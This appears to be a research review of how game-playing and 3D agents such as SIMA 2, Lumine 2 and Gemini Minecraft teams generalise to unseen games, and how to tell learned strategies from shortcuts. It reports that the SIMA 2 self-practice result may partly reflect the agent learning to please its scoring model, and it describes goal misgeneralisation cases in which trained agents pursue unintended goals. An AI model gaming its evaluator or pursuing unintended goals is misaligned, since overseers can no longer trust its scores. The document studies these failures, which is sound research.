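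People found these tasks difficult too. The SIMA Team recruited people who had played video games but never ASKA or Minecraft, and gave them written instructions on the controls and basic mechanics. On their first attempts, they succeeded at roughly 19% of a subset of 16 Minecraft tasks and 32% of a subset of 25 ASKA tasks. The SIMA Team describes SIMA 2 as approaching this level but warns against drawing strong conclusions from the comparison. People more often ran out of time, while the agent more often explored poorly.

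The researchers used people's first attempts because people learned so quickly. Within two or three tasks, a player had learned the game's mechanics and layout and no longer counted as a beginner. Even if SIMA 2 matched people on their first task, people might be well ahead by their fourth.

### Is it the pretraining that helps?

Comparing SIMA 2 with SIMA 1 does not isolate the effect of pretraining. SIMA 1 already used pretrained networks for vision, although it learned language from scratch. SIMA 2 also had the reasoning examples, the reinforcement learning stage and an additional training game. A cleaner experiment would train two copies of the same network on the same gameplay, with only one of them pretrained beforehand.

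*NitroGen* (Magne, Awadalla and colleagues, 2026) also compares a pretrained model with one trained from scratch, but uses a different kind of pretraining, on 40,000 hours of gameplay videos from more than 1,000 2D and 3D games. After further training on games absent from the videos, the pretrained model's success rate was up to 52% higher, in relative terms, than that of the model trained from scratch. A 52% relative gain would raise a success rate of 40% to about 61%. Pretraining clearly helped the model learn new games, but the experiment tested adaptation rather than zero-shot performance.

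*Game2Player* (2026) made the opposite comparison, testing pretrained models with and without training on gameplay. Training raised their scores on GameWorld by more than 20 points, although none of GameWorld's games appeared in the training collection. GameWorld covers video games in general, not just 3D worlds, but the result fits with the low scores of the untuned Gemini models. Training on some games seems to teach pretrained models skills they can use in others.

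### A suction tool and generated scenery

The game *The Gunk* comes closest to testing SIMA 2 on an unseen mechanism. The player cleans slime off a planet with a handheld suction device, which works unlike anything in the training games. SIMA 2 got through the first 15 to 20 minutes with a person giving it instructions. It scanned objects, climbed ledges, jumped over gaps and cleared two areas of slime.

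SIMA 2 worked out how to use the suction tool from the words "ABSORB" and "HOLD" on the screen, concluding that it should hold down the left mouse button. Reading such prompts is an advantage over agents trained from scratch, and it will be useful in many games because designers usually explain new mechanisms on the screen. But it is a different ability from AdA's, which had to find hidden rules by trying things. Removing the prompts would show whether SIMA 2 could do that too. The test was also easier because a person told SIMA 2 what to do next, so it only had to work out how.

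Genie 3 generates a world from a text description or an image and extends it as the player moves. SIMA 2 had trained only in games and research environments, but it could walk to named objects in photorealistic streets and landscapes generated by Genie 3. These scenes differed from its training environments mainly in appearance, though many entrants in the Animal-AI contest had struggled with much milder changes of appearance.

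The SIMA Team gives examples of zero-shot play in both *The Gunk* and Genie 3, but no success rates. The examples show what the agent can do, but not how often it succeeds.

### Practising alone in ASKA

SIMA 2 can also practise in a new game without recordings of human play. One Gemini model generates a task, SIMA 2 attempts it, and another Gemini model scores a video of the attempt from 0 to 100. A score of 50 or more counts as success. The researchers train SIMA 2 on its scored attempts and repeat the process.

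SIMA 2 first practised in ASKA on a fixed set of tasks, such as gathering berries and putting out a campfire. Before practising, it succeeded on fewer than a quarter of them. After several rounds, it scored above 50 on every task and averaged higher than people who had played ASKA for hours.

This result probably exaggerates the improvement. SIMA 2 had practised exactly the tasks in the test, and the model that scored the test had also provided the rewards in training. The agent may partly have learned to behave in ways that model scores highly.

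In a second, more convincing experiment, a Gemini model chose the practice tasks, concentrating on skills that help a player advance. A person then guided the agent through the early stages of the game. It got much further than the original SIMA 2 and built a shelter within an hour. It had also learned to use ASKA's crafting menu, which is quite unlike those in the training games and which the original agent had struggled to use.

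Practice in one set of worlds can also help in others. After SIMA 2 practised in urban scenes made by Genie 3, its scores rose on most of the tasks in natural scenes, where it had not practised.

### Had Gemini already read about the games?

The main objection to SIMA 2's Minecraft result is that Minecraft was never really unseen. People have written guides to almost everything in the game, and Gemini's pretraining data must include many of them. The SIMA Team knew this, and used Minecraft partly to test whether the agent could apply what Gemini had learned in pretraining. Its success shows that an agent can act on general knowledge of a game without having practised playing it. This ability is useful, but it is poor evidence that the agent could handle rules its pretraining data didn't cover.

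The SIMA Team replies that ASKA was recent. It was released in early access in June 2024, and far less has been written about it. But the SIMA 2 paper appeared a year and a half later, so Gemini's training data could have included guides to the game and discussions of it. ASKA is also similar to Valheim, another Viking survival game, in which SIMA 2 had trained extensively. Neither held-out game meets the standard described earlier for testing pretrained agents, which is a new world with rules that other games do not share.

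However, SIMA 2 may not have depended entirely on knowledge of these particular games. If it had, its advantage over SIMA 1 should have been much larger in Minecraft than in the less familiar ASKA, but the advantage was more than 10 points in both. This is weak evidence, because the tasks in the two games may differ in difficulty.

A better clue comes from a task in ASKA where the agent had to find a campfire. SIMA 1 had encountered campfires in training but had trouble applying what it had learned in a game that looked different. SIMA 2 spotted something in the distance, wrote that it might be a campfire, went to check and stopped when it got there. It needed only a general idea of what campfires look like, not a guide to ASKA.

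Pretraining can therefore help in at least two ways. It can provide facts about a particular game, which are no use in a game nobody has written about. It can also provide general knowledge of objects, words and menus, which should be useful in any world that resembles others. Neither kind of knowledge would let an agent predict what happens when a yellow sphere touches a black cube in XLand 2.0.

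### Lumine 2 and whole storylines

SIMA 2 was measured on short tasks and could remember only a little of what it had just done. The Lumine agents play for hours. The first one, described in *Lumine* (2025), learned to play the open-world adventure *Genshin Impact*. Without further training, it completed the first mission in an unseen region of the game in about an hour. It also played two games that were absent from its training, finishing a 100-minute mission in *Wuthering Waves* and the opening chapter of *Honkai: Star Rail*, which took about five hours. However, *Wuthering Waves* plays much like *Genshin Impact*, and *Honkai: Star Rail* comes from *Genshin Impact*'s developer.

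*Lumine 2* (Zou, 2026) presents a successor trained on more than 10,000 hours of play in 134 games. The agent sees only the screen and uses a keyboard and mouse. It remembers the last 24 seconds in detail and several minutes more in condensed form. According to Faisal (2026), *Open AI Agent Lumine 2 Beats Cyberpunk 2077 in 23.7 Hours*, its pretrained model is Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B.

Lumine 2 completed *Phantom Liberty*, an expansion to *Cyberpunk 2077*, having never seen its missions, characters or new part of the city. This result is more relevant here than its best-known achievement, finishing the main story of *Cyberpunk 2077* in 23.7 hours, because it had trained on the base game. It already knew the controls, menus and most of the combat, so the expansion was closer to a set of new levels than to a new game. The expansion had also been out since 2023, so the pretraining data could have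 included walkthroughs. Still, completing a long story without having practised its missions is far beyond anything SIMA 2 did in an unseen game.

Lumine 2 also played games that were absent from its gameplay training. Faisal counts 14 of them among the 35 games evaluated and reports that the agent made hours of progress in each. These results are hard to judge because the published material does not include success rates for individual games or the number of retries. Many story-driven games also mark the next destination on the screen and explain new controls as they come up, which could make progress easier. Scores for first-time human players over the same number of hours would provide a comparison.

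The martial arts game *Phantom Blade Zero* is the most interesting of these titles because it is so new. TechNode's *Phantom Blade Zero to launch on Sept 9 2026* (2025) gives a release date less than three months before the Lumine 2 paper. If Qwen3.5's training data ended before the release, it could have included trailers and previews but no full walkthroughs, so detailed knowledge of the game cannot explain Lumine 2's progress. Knowledge of the genre still could, since the agent had plenty of practice with other action games.

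Zou reports that the agent's repeated failures now have more to do with memory and with learning from earlier events in the same session than with controlling the character. An agent needs both to work out an unseen rule. For example, if it pulls a lever and sees a bridge rise, but forgets this ten minutes later, it will have to discover what the lever does again.

### Unseen goals in Minecraft

SIMA 2 can use knowledge from text, and agents can also learn about a world from video. Pantograph's *A General Goal-Conditioned Minecraft Model* (2026) describes Pan, a 4-billion-parameter model that learns to pursue goals from recordings. Ordinary videos don't record rewards or the player's key presses, so Pantograph, a robotics company, had to start training Pan without either.

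Its solution is to treat a later frame of a video as the goal of everything that came before. If a video ends with a finished stone tower, the earlier frames become an example of how to build that tower, whatever the player had in mind. From many such examples, the model learns to estimate how likely a player is to reach a goal image $g$ from the current situation $s$:

$$V(s, g) \approx \Pr(\text{the player later reaches } g \mid s)$$

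It also learns what the next frame tends to look like when a player is heading for a particular goal. A smaller set of recordings that include the player's actions then teaches it how to act. This step is easier than learning to play from nothing, because the agent does not have to plan a whole route if it can tell which immediate action makes the goal more likely.

A person gives Pan a task by showing it a picture of the desired result, such as a wall with a gap filled in or a field with three tilled blocks. Pantograph reports that Pan can fight, find particular objects, build structures and get through difficult obstacle courses. Pan had not trained specifically on any of these goals, and some of the environments were unlike those it had seen.

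These tests used new goals and new arrangements of familiar blocks, but the rules of the game were not new, because Pan learned from Minecraft videos and can act only in Minecraft. The first XLand similarly changed the goals and kept the physics the same. A picture of the finished result also gives the agent more information than an instruction such as "make a shelter", because it shows which materials to use and where they go.

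### Minecraft through code

Faldor, Singh and Raileanu reported in *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (October 2026) that four agents defeated the Ender Dragon, Minecraft's final boss, 27 hours and 14 minutes after starting with nothing. The agents used one of Google's Gemini 4 models and had no special training for the game. Their instructions about it were a single paragraph that stated the goal and gave no advice on strategy.

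These agents played without seeing the screen, by writing short programs with Mineflayer, a software library for Minecraft bots, and reading the text that came back. A program might tell the character to walk to certain coordinates and mine all the iron within 16 blocks. Mineflayer reports exactly which blocks and creatures are nearby, including blocks hidden behind rock, and an add-on plans routes around obstacles. Faldor and colleagues acknowledge that it is still much harder to play as SIMA 2 does, by looking at the screen and pressing keys.

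The game generated a new world at random, but Gemini 4 had already learned a lot about both Minecraft and Mineflayer. Faldor and colleagues say that the run does not test whether the agents can play an unseen game. The agents could also have searched the web, but none of their programs, chat messages or reports refers to a web source.

In one episode, an agent used this knowledge to locate an underground stronghold, which a player has to find to reach the dragon. A thrown item called an Eye of Ender flies towards the nearest stronghold. The agent threw two eyes from different places, recorded their flight and calculated where the two lines crossed. The result was 43 metres from the portal room, more than a kilometre from the agents' village. The agent had to apply a familiar rule to an unfamiliar map, much as an Avalon agent has to find the narrow part of a new chasm.

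Knowing the rules did not guarantee that the agents used them. Guides to the fight explain that crystals on top of tall pillars heal the dragon. The agents reached the dragon's dimension after about 13 hours, but it took until about hour 21 for one of them to point out that the crystals were keeping the dragon at full health and work out how to reach them by stacking dirt. The team took almost five hours to destroy all ten crystals. The dragon caused 69 of the agents' 605 deaths during the run.

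The agents also learned things during the run that were probably not in any guide. Nineteen minutes in, one of them warned the others about a quirk in how Mineflayer handles crafting. A function that works around it later appeared in 655 of their 2,783 programs. The agents could write notes in a shared memory, so a discovery from the first hour was still available on the second day. This let them adapt without further training, and it addresses the kind of forgetting that limits Lumine 2.

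This was a single attempt on the Easy setting, and one attempt does not show how often such a team would succeed. A person is usually estimated to take about 45 hours to finish Minecraft. The four agents took less elapsed time, but their combined play time was about 109 hours.

### Escape rooms without a guide

Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) argue in *EscapeCraft* that Minecraft is so popular that it is hard to separate what a model discovers in the game from what it already knew. Their program instead generates furnished 3D rooms that a model has to escape. Each room did not exist before the test, so the model can't have learned where the key is from a guide.

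The difficulty setting is the number of steps in the solution:

| Level | What the model has to do | Rooms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | find the door and open it | 11 |
| 2 | find a key or a password first, then open the door | 11 |
| 3 | find both a key and a password, then open the door | 21 |

For example, a note might contain the password to a locked box that holds the key. Unlike SIMA 2, the models had no training on gameplay. They chose from simple actions such as moving forward, turning, looking at a point, grabbing an object and using it.

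Models of all sizes could escape from rooms at level 1, but performance dropped sharply as the solutions grew longer. The best models, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, still escaped often, but they needed more than twice as many steps as people, and their attempts to interact with objects succeeded only about half as often. GPT-4o tended to repeat earlier actions when the solution was long, while Gemini often got stuck in corners.

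The drop occurs even though rooms at the higher levels are less cluttered, with about 15 objects on average compared with about 20 at level 1, which leaves the model fewer places to search when it needs a key. But solutions at the higher levels are longer, which gives the model more chances to fail, as in Avalon's chains of obstacles. Level 2 also adds a new requirement, since a model that just walks up to the door and tries it will succeed at level 1 but fail at level 2.

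Eleven rooms are also too few for precise scores. A model that escaped from all 11 would have a 95% Wilson interval of 74% to 100% for its escape rate. A larger test is possible because Wang and colleagues' generator can produce more rooms, and rooms with longer solutions.

EscapeCraft's levels were new to the models, but every model had already read that keys open locks and that notes can contain passwords. The failures therefore had little to do with unfamiliar rules. The models mostly had trouble seeing where they were, remembering what they had tried and using what they had picked up. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro date from 2024, and the later Minecraft run shows that newer models handle long sequences of steps much better. But that run bypassed vision, so it does not show whether those models would still get stuck in corners.

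## How can one tell a transferable strategy from a shortcut?

Albrecht and colleagues saw that some Avalon agents had learned an unplanned way to open doors, gripping the latch and jumping instead of raising a hand to lift it. This worked reliably, so the agents scored as if they had used the latch normally. The researchers comment that the agents managed it "without necessarily understanding doors".

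A low score can make an agent seem less capable than it is. *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation* (Burden, Voudouris and colleagues, 2023) describes an Animal-AI level in which food disappears behind one of three walls and the agent must cross ramps to reach it. An agent that fails may not know that hidden food still exists, or it may know this but forget which wall to go to or fall off a ramp.

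To find out what lies behind a score, an experimenter needs levels on which a strategy and a shortcut would lead to different behaviour.

### Following the wrong partner

Goal misgeneralisation occurs when an agent keeps its skills on new levels but uses them to pursue a goal its designers did not intend. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes a 3D case that nobody had set up to produce this behaviour. The agent had to visit coloured spheres in an order that changed every episode. It earned a positive reward for reaching the correct next sphere and a negative reward for a wrong one.

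The agent was not told the order in which to visit the spheres, but many training episodes included a partner bot that visited them correctly, and the agent learned to follow it. Because the bot sometimes vanished partway through an episode, the agent also learned to remember the order and continue alone. It received no direct reward for following, though it had a side task of predicting the partner's position, which may have made the partner more prominent.

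Shah and colleagues then replaced the partner with a bot that visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent followed it past obstacles from one penalty to the next and scored far below one that acted at random. Following the bot at first was reasonable, since partners had always been right. But the agent should have stopped after the penalties began, because it received its past rewards as an input and could have used them to detect the problem.

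When the researchers instead flipped the agent's visual input upside down, the agent got stuck near the edge of the map. Shah and colleagues class this as a loss of capability. This failure also hurt the agent's score less, because an agent that does nothing collects no penalties.

Their definition requires that the agent's behaviour fit some unintended goal and that the agent still have the abilities the intended goal requires. They count an ability as present if a little further training would bring it out. The network doesn't have to contain anything like a desire.

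### How many exceptions does training need?

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, deliberately caused agents to learn shortcuts in generated 2D games, where they could also measure what prevented it. They trained CoinRun agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When they moved the coin to a random place, the agents generally ignored it and ran to the end, still avoiding the obstacles.

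In another game, agents earned a reward for each chest they opened, and opening a chest used up a key. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so it made sense to collect every key. In test mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agents still went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Some spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in the on-screen inventory.

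Langosco and colleagues greatly reduced the agent's pursuit of the wrong goal by placing the coin at random in just 2% of the CoinRun training levels, the smallest nonzero share they tried. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, used three similar 2D mazes to test smaller shares of training levels on which the wrong goal earns less than the right one.

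| Maze | Wrong goal | Exceptions needed in ordinary training |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese usually in one corner | go to the corner | about 10% |
| Cheese usually on a dish | go to the dish | about 1% |
| Keys usually scarcer than chests | collect keys | about 10% |

A simple bound explains why a few exceptions may not be enough. Suppose the return on every level lies between 0 and 1, and a share $\alpha$ of the training levels are exceptions. An agent that pursues the wrong goal perfectly does as well as possible on all the other levels and loses at most 1 on each exception. Therefore

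$$\text{best possible average return} - \text{this agent's average return} \le \alpha$$

If the wrong goal fails in only 1% of training tasks, pursuing it lowers the agent's average score by at most 0.01. Training that stops that far short of the best possible score may never correct the goal.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tested a way to show agents more exceptions, by selecting training levels with high regret, which is the best possible return minus the agent's own. An agent that always runs to the corner has high regret wherever the cheese is elsewhere, so those levels are selected often. In the corner maze, agents trained this way learned the right goal when only 1% of the generated levels were exceptions.

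The method depends on a good estimate of the best possible return. One version used the highest return the agent had achieved on the level. In the maze with keys and chests, agents rarely did well on the exceptions by luck, so this estimate was too low, and the most flexible form of the method did worse than ordinary training. When given the exact best return, it worked at every share of exceptions tested, down to 0.001%.

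### Separating two cues

If two cues always occur together in training, an experimenter can test which one the agent uses by putting them in different places. An agent with a transferable strategy should follow the cue that the task depends on, while an agent that follows the other cue has learned a shortcut. If the agent wanders or gets stuck, it has probably lost a skill, and the test doesn't show whether it had learned a transferable strategy or a shortcut.

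In *Attacca*, Seo and Yoon (2026) ran such a test in Minecraft with ROCKET-2, an agent that receives its task as a picture with the target marked. During training, the picture came from the same world as the recorded play, so the agent could learn either to look for the marked object or to move until its own view matched the picture. Seo and Yoon gave it three kinds of picture, with 100 attempts for each. They also tested their own agent, Attacca, which had trained with pictures from other worlds.

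| Picture of the target | ROCKET-2 | Attacca |
|---|---|---|
| Same world, taken close up | 75% | 89% |
| Same world, taken from far away | 24% | 89% |
| Different world | 30% | 81% |

ROCKET-2 did well only when matching its view to the picture also brought it within reach of the target. In one attempt with a picture taken from far away, it found the diamond ore and came close to it, then backed away and stopped where its view resembled the picture. This is strong evidence of a shortcut, because the agent had already found the ore.

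The attempts using pictures from other worlds provide weaker evidence. In one, ROCKET-2 spotted the ore, lost track of it and walked past, which could be a failure of recognition. Attacca did better, but this doesn't show that varied pictures alone solve the problem, because it also had extra training in marking the target and in distinguishing searching from approaching.

The same kind of test can distinguish between two descriptions of a shortcut. Langosco and colleagues' CoinRun agents might have been heading right or heading for the wall at the end of the level. When the researchers made the wall passable, agents reached it in 114 cases, and each time they walked through and kept going right.

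Agents can learn to rely on different cues even when the levels and rewards are identical. *Tell me why! Explanations support learning relational and causal structure* (2021) trained agents to pick the odd object out of a group, where the correct object always differed from the others in colour, shape and texture. When each feature singled out a different object, agents mostly chose by colour. Agents that had also learned to explain the answer in terms of one feature chose by that feature more than 85% of the time.

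### Changing one thing at a time

DeepMind's 2019 memory tasks changed size and goal position together, so either change could explain a failure. Changing one parameter at a time avoids this ambiguity. If the agent's behaviour shifts when an irrelevant feature changes, it relied on that feature as a shortcut. Behaviour that shifts only with features that matter to the task is evidence of a transferable strategy.

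A test meant to change one feature can accidentally change others. Langosco and colleagues trained agents to reach a yellow line in a 2D maze, then offered them a red line and a yellow gem. The agents chose the gem 89% of the time, apparently because they had learned the colour and not the shape. But *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramanauskas and Şimşek, 2023) reports that the agents saw a shrunken version of the image, in which lines were invisible about half the time and gems only about a fifth of the time.

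Ramanauskas and Şimşek built a simpler maze in which both objects stayed visible and trained 100 agents that differed only in their random seed. Most agents still strongly preferred the yellow gem to a red line, but many preferred a green line to the gem. Digital images store colour in separate red, green and blue channels, and yellow appears in both the red and green channels. Some agents had apparently learned to find the target in the green channel and others in the red, so "colour rather than shape" was too coarse a description of what they had learned.

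Only the seed determined which kind of agent training produced, so a diagnosis of one trained network may not hold for another. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found that shape usually mattered more than colour in other 2D mazes, so agents do not favour colour in general.

### Removing the supposed cue

If an agent does equally well without a cue, it didn't need the cue. A drop in success is harder to interpret, because removing the cue may also have made the level more difficult or less familiar.

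The agents without cameras in *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents* reached their goal in 95.1% of episodes in unfamiliar houses. An agent with a depth camera succeeded about as often (94.0%) and took more direct routes. A high success rate on this task is therefore not evidence that an agent recognises rooms or furniture. The agents without cameras almost always failed when they also had no memory.

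These agents trained without vision, so the experiment shows what the task requires but doesn't show what a sighted agent relies on. To find out what a sighted agent relies on, an experimenter would have to remove the camera input from an agent that trained with it. Sudden blackness might disrupt the agent's behaviour for reasons unrelated to navigation, so a blurred or misleading image could be a useful second test.

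Making the target invisible also shows how often an agent reaches it by accident. Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that an agent on its way to a yellow line stepped on an invisible object in about 20% of mazes, so they counted choosing the line in 80% of mazes as a complete preference for it. Langosco and colleagues likewise used an invisible coin. Even agents that had always seen the coin at the end of the level missed a visible coin slightly less often than an invisible one, so they weren't ignoring it entirely.

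### Sorting failures by cause

Recording where each attempt failed can help distinguish a missing strategy from a missing skill. In one series of Minecraft tasks, Seo and Yoon examined the 28 episodes in which ROCKET-2 had to find and mine diamond ore. The ore came into view in 27 of them, so better searching would have helped in at most one, but the agent mined the ore in only 4. Attacca mined it in 39 of 42 episodes.

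When a log isn't enough, the pattern of results across many levels can help. Burden and colleagues estimate each ability from how an agent's success changes with the demands of the level. Their model of the Animal-AI contest entrants, leaving out random noise and any preference for left or right, is roughly

$$P(\text{success}) \approx \sigma(a_{\text{nav}} - d_{\text{nav}}) \times \sigma(a_{\text{vis}} - d_{\text{vis}})$$

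Here $a$ is the agent's ability at navigation or vision, $d$ is how much of that ability the level requires, and $\sigma$ turns the difference into a number between 0 and 1. The two factors are multiplied because an agent that can't steer will fail even if it sees well. An agent that fails mainly when the food is small probably has poor vision, while one that fails mainly when the food is far away or behind it probably has poor navigation.

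To check the approach, one team simulated the results of 30 invented agents on object-permanence tests, and a second team tried to work out what each agent could do. The second team described about 75% of the agents correctly and was especially good at finding a single weakness. It failed to spot the "fraudsters", such as agents that simply went to where they had last seen the food. This limitation is serious here because a shortcut that works on nearly every test level leaves few failures to analyse.

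The test levels can also contain misleading regularities. One invented agent could find hidden food only under cups. The second team's model wrongly estimated that the agent had trouble with platforms, because only the cup levels had no platforms.

Langosco and colleagues offer a more formal way to tell a wrong goal from a lost skill. They calculate whether an agent's path is more probable if the agent was pursuing some goal or following an arbitrary rule. In a small 2D grid, the probability that the path was goal-directed was above 99.9% when the agent went to the wrong place and about 7% when it got stuck. The calculation must cover every goal the agent might have, which quickly becomes impractical in larger worlds.

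### Looking inside the network

An experimenter can also check whether the network represents the information a strategy would need. The blind navigation agents had no collision sensor, but a simple classifier could tell from their memory whether the last move had ended in a collision, with 98% accuracy against 50% for guessing. The researchers also recovered detailed maps of a house's free space from the same memory.

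A network may still hold information that it doesn't use in its decisions. To test this, the study copied one agent's memory at the end of a trip into a second agent, which then made the same trip. The second agent did far better than without the memory, and it usually skipped the first agent's detours. This is much stronger evidence of a strategy than the classifier result, because changing the memory changed the behaviour. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies similar methods to Sokoban, a 2D puzzle about pushing boxes, and reports evidence that agents plan ahead in that game. It is not yet known whether agents in general learn to do so.

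Many agents also calculate a value, an estimate of the reward still to come. When the XLand agent's slab landed as a ramp, Stooke and colleagues saw this estimate rise sharply before the agent walked up it. The agent seems to have recognised the solution, even if it had been throwing objects at random until then.

Value estimates don't always show which shortcut guides an agent's actions, though. In CoinRun, the estimate was highest beside the end wall, and a coin made no noticeable difference to it. Yet the agents walked through the wall when they could. The part of the network that estimated value and the part that chose actions had learned different shortcuts.

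### A key under a lamp

Suppose an agent trains in generated 3D buildings, where it has to find a key, unlock a door and eat the food behind it. The generator happens to hang a lamp above the key in every training level. The agent solves 90 of 100 levels with new seeds, but those levels have the lamp too. It may have learned to search for keys, or only to walk to the lamp, grab whatever is there and go to the door.

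Suppose every key an agent has seen was under a lamp. To test what it learned, the experimenter puts the lamp and the key in different rooms. Going to the lamp first therefore proves little. If the agent then searches the other rooms, it has a strategy for finding keys, but if it waits under the lamp or goes to the door without the key, it has a shortcut.

Next, the experimenter changes only the distance between the lamp and the key. Success stays near 90% as long as the key is visible from the lamp, and falls once a wall hides it. The agent evidently recognises a key when it sees one, but relies on the lamp to get close enough to one. The experimenter then removes the lamp and brightens the rest of the room so that darkness can't explain the result. If success drops again, this supports the same conclusion.

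The log of the 60 failures with separated lamp and key might look like this:

| What happened | Failures | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Never saw the key | 42 | poor search without the lamp |
| Had the key but couldn't fit it into the lock | 12 | motor skill |
| Had the key but ran out of time | 6 | slow movement or a short time limit |

Eighteen of the failures are therefore not evidence against the agent's strategy. The other 42 count against it only if the key could be found in time. One can check this by running a second agent, trained with keys in random places, on the same levels.

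Finally, the experimenter trains a classifier to detect from the agent's memory whether it is carrying a key, then alters the memory of an empty-handed agent to indicate that it has one. If the agent then turns towards the door, its memory of the key guides its actions. If it was already going to the door after every visit to a lamp, going from lamp to door is probably a habit.

One more level, with the door open from the start, would test which goal the agent has learned. If the agent still fetches the key first, it may have learned to collect keys, as the agents did in the maze with the chests.

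### Is there really a difference?

A sceptic could object that "strategy" and "shortcut" are just names for behaviours that generalise more or less widely. Every policy relies on some regularity. Jumping while holding a latch works on latches that lift but would probably fail on a sliding bolt, as would lifting the latch by hand. Whether a goal is wrong also depends on what the designers wanted. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that choosing the yellow gem is an error only if the agent was supposed to collect lines.

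The labels "transferable strategy" and "shortcut" make sense only relative to a set of levels and an intended goal. But two behaviours can transfer equally well and still fail on different levels. "Go right" and "go to the wall" earn the same score on every ordinary CoinRun level, but if the wall is made passable, only "go right" takes the agent through it. Knowing which behaviour an agent has learned therefore allows predictions that can't be made from its score alone.

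Brown and Young provide the best evidence that such predictions can work. They trained 108 agents to reach particular objects in 2D mazes, with some agents trained on one object and then another. They tested every agent on 276 pairs of objects, many of which it had never seen. For each agent, they used three quarters of the pairs to give every object a single preference score. In about 90% of the remaining pairs, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often.

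Training had not required the agents to be so consistent. Their preferences also depended on their history, and they often still favoured features of the first target after training on the second. In the 3D Animal-AI tests, Burden and colleagues' estimates of ability predicted success on new levels better than the average score did, at least for agents that were neither very good nor very bad.

The sceptic can reply that these predictions require only an accurate description of the behaviour, without classifying it as a transferable strategy or a shortcut. This seems correct, and is a good reason to describe what an agent does and where that should stop working. For Avalon's doors, a low ceiling would be a suitable test, because it prevents jumping but leaves room to lift the latch by hand.

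## What in training helps agents on harder and unfamiliar levels?

Two agents with the same network and learning algorithm can generalise very differently if they trained on different levels. Few studies in 3D worlds have varied one feature of the training levels at a time, so some of the evidence below comes from 2D games.

### How many levels does an agent need?

In *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2020) used the 16 2D games of Procgen to measure how the number of training levels affects performance on new levels from the same generator. For each game, they trained agents with PPO on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels. Every agent trained for 200 million steps, so agents with fewer levels replayed each one more often.

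OpenAI's announcement *Procgen Benchmark* (2019) reports that in almost every game, agents trained on few levels did much better on those levels than on new ones. Agents needed 500 to 1,000 training levels before they could generalise to new ones at all, and closing the gap took as many as 10,000 in some games.

In many games, once the training set was large enough, adding levels also raised the agents' scores on the training levels. This is surprising because a larger set is harder to memorise. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that a varied set works as a curriculum, because an agent that learns something general from one level can use it on the next.

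They also trained agents on levels in a fixed order, as in many older video games. An agent moved on to the next level only if it completed the current one, and any failure ended the episode. The agents became competent at the first several levels but rarely got past the 20th. Tests with levels in random order showed that the agents had learned almost nothing that applied to other levels.

Larger networks also generalised better after training on 500 Procgen levels, as they later did in the XLand experiments with AdA.

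Choi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Sim-to-Real VLA Reinforcement Learning with Generative 3D Worlds*, ran a similar experiment in 3D with a simulated robot arm that had to pick up one object and put it on another. They started from a pretrained policy that succeeded in 9.6% of attempts in unseen scenes. They then trained copies of it by reinforcement learning on 1 to 50 generated scenes, using the same amount of computation for each copy.

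| Training scenes | Success in training scenes | Success in 50 unseen scenes | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.3% | 53.2% | 41.1 |
| 3 | 88.7% | 61.3% | 27.4 |
| 10 | 87.0% | 72.4% | 14.6 |
| 25 | 84.3% | 77.6% | 6.7 |
| 50 | 80.5% | 77.9% | 2.6 |

About a third of the reduction in the gap came from worse results in the training scenes, where the robot had less practice per scene as the number of scenes grew. The rest came from better results in unseen scenes, and most of that improvement came with the first 25 training scenes.

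The count of fifty scenes isn't comparable to Procgen's 10,000 levels, because each scene appeared with many different camera angles, lighting conditions and object positions, and so provided many levels in the sense used here. The robot policy had also learned to pick up objects before this training began.

The unseen scenes had new backgrounds and objects but the same task, so they were not designed to be harder and contained no new rules. Even so, when the objects came from another 3D generator, the policy trained on 50 scenes succeeded 63.3% of the time, 17.2 percentage points less than in its training scenes.

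The generator can matter as much as the number of scenes. *SAGE* (2026) describes a system that generates furnished rooms and uses a physics simulator to check that the objects stay in place. A mobile robot learned from demonstrations to move a can from one table to another. Its success in held-out rooms rose with the number of training rooms, but the number of demonstrations rose too. A better-controlled comparison trained other policies on the same number of rooms and demonstrations from two simplified generators, which skipped the physics check and used objects from a library instead of making new ones.

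| Training rooms from | Tested in simplified rooms, version 1 | Tested in simplified rooms, version 2 | Tested in SAGE rooms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified generator 1 | 13.2% | 9.3% | 14.4% |
| Simplified generator 2 | 13.5% | 16.2% | 13.1% |
| SAGE | 39.1% | 24.7% | 46.0% |

The policy trained in SAGE's rooms did best everywhere, even in rooms from the generators used to train the other policies. The comparison can't show whether the physics check or the greater variety of objects helped more.

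### Does it help to start with easy levels?

Justesen, Khalifa and colleagues (2018), in *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation*, tested this in four 2D games. Their generators have a difficulty setting from 0 to 1, which followed almost the same rule as Avalon's later curriculum, in steps of 0.01. For comparison, other agents trained only at difficulty 1. The table shows average scores on new levels at difficulty 1:

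| Game | Highest possible score | Trained only at difficulty 1 | Trained with rising difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frogs | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.57 |
| Zelda | 6.87 | 4.38 | 4.51 |
| Solarfox | 51.83 | 32.43 | 21.40 |
| Boulderdash | 29.80 | 8.32 | 4.86 |

Raising the difficulty of levels during training let agents win at Frogs, which they never did otherwise. It helped slightly in Zelda and led to worse results in Solarfox and Boulderdash. In Frogs, the player has to cross roads and rivers to reach a goal and scores only by winning. An untrained agent almost never wins a hard level, so it has nothing to learn from. In Solarfox and Boulderdash, the player collects gems along the way, which probably lets an agent learn something even from levels it loses.

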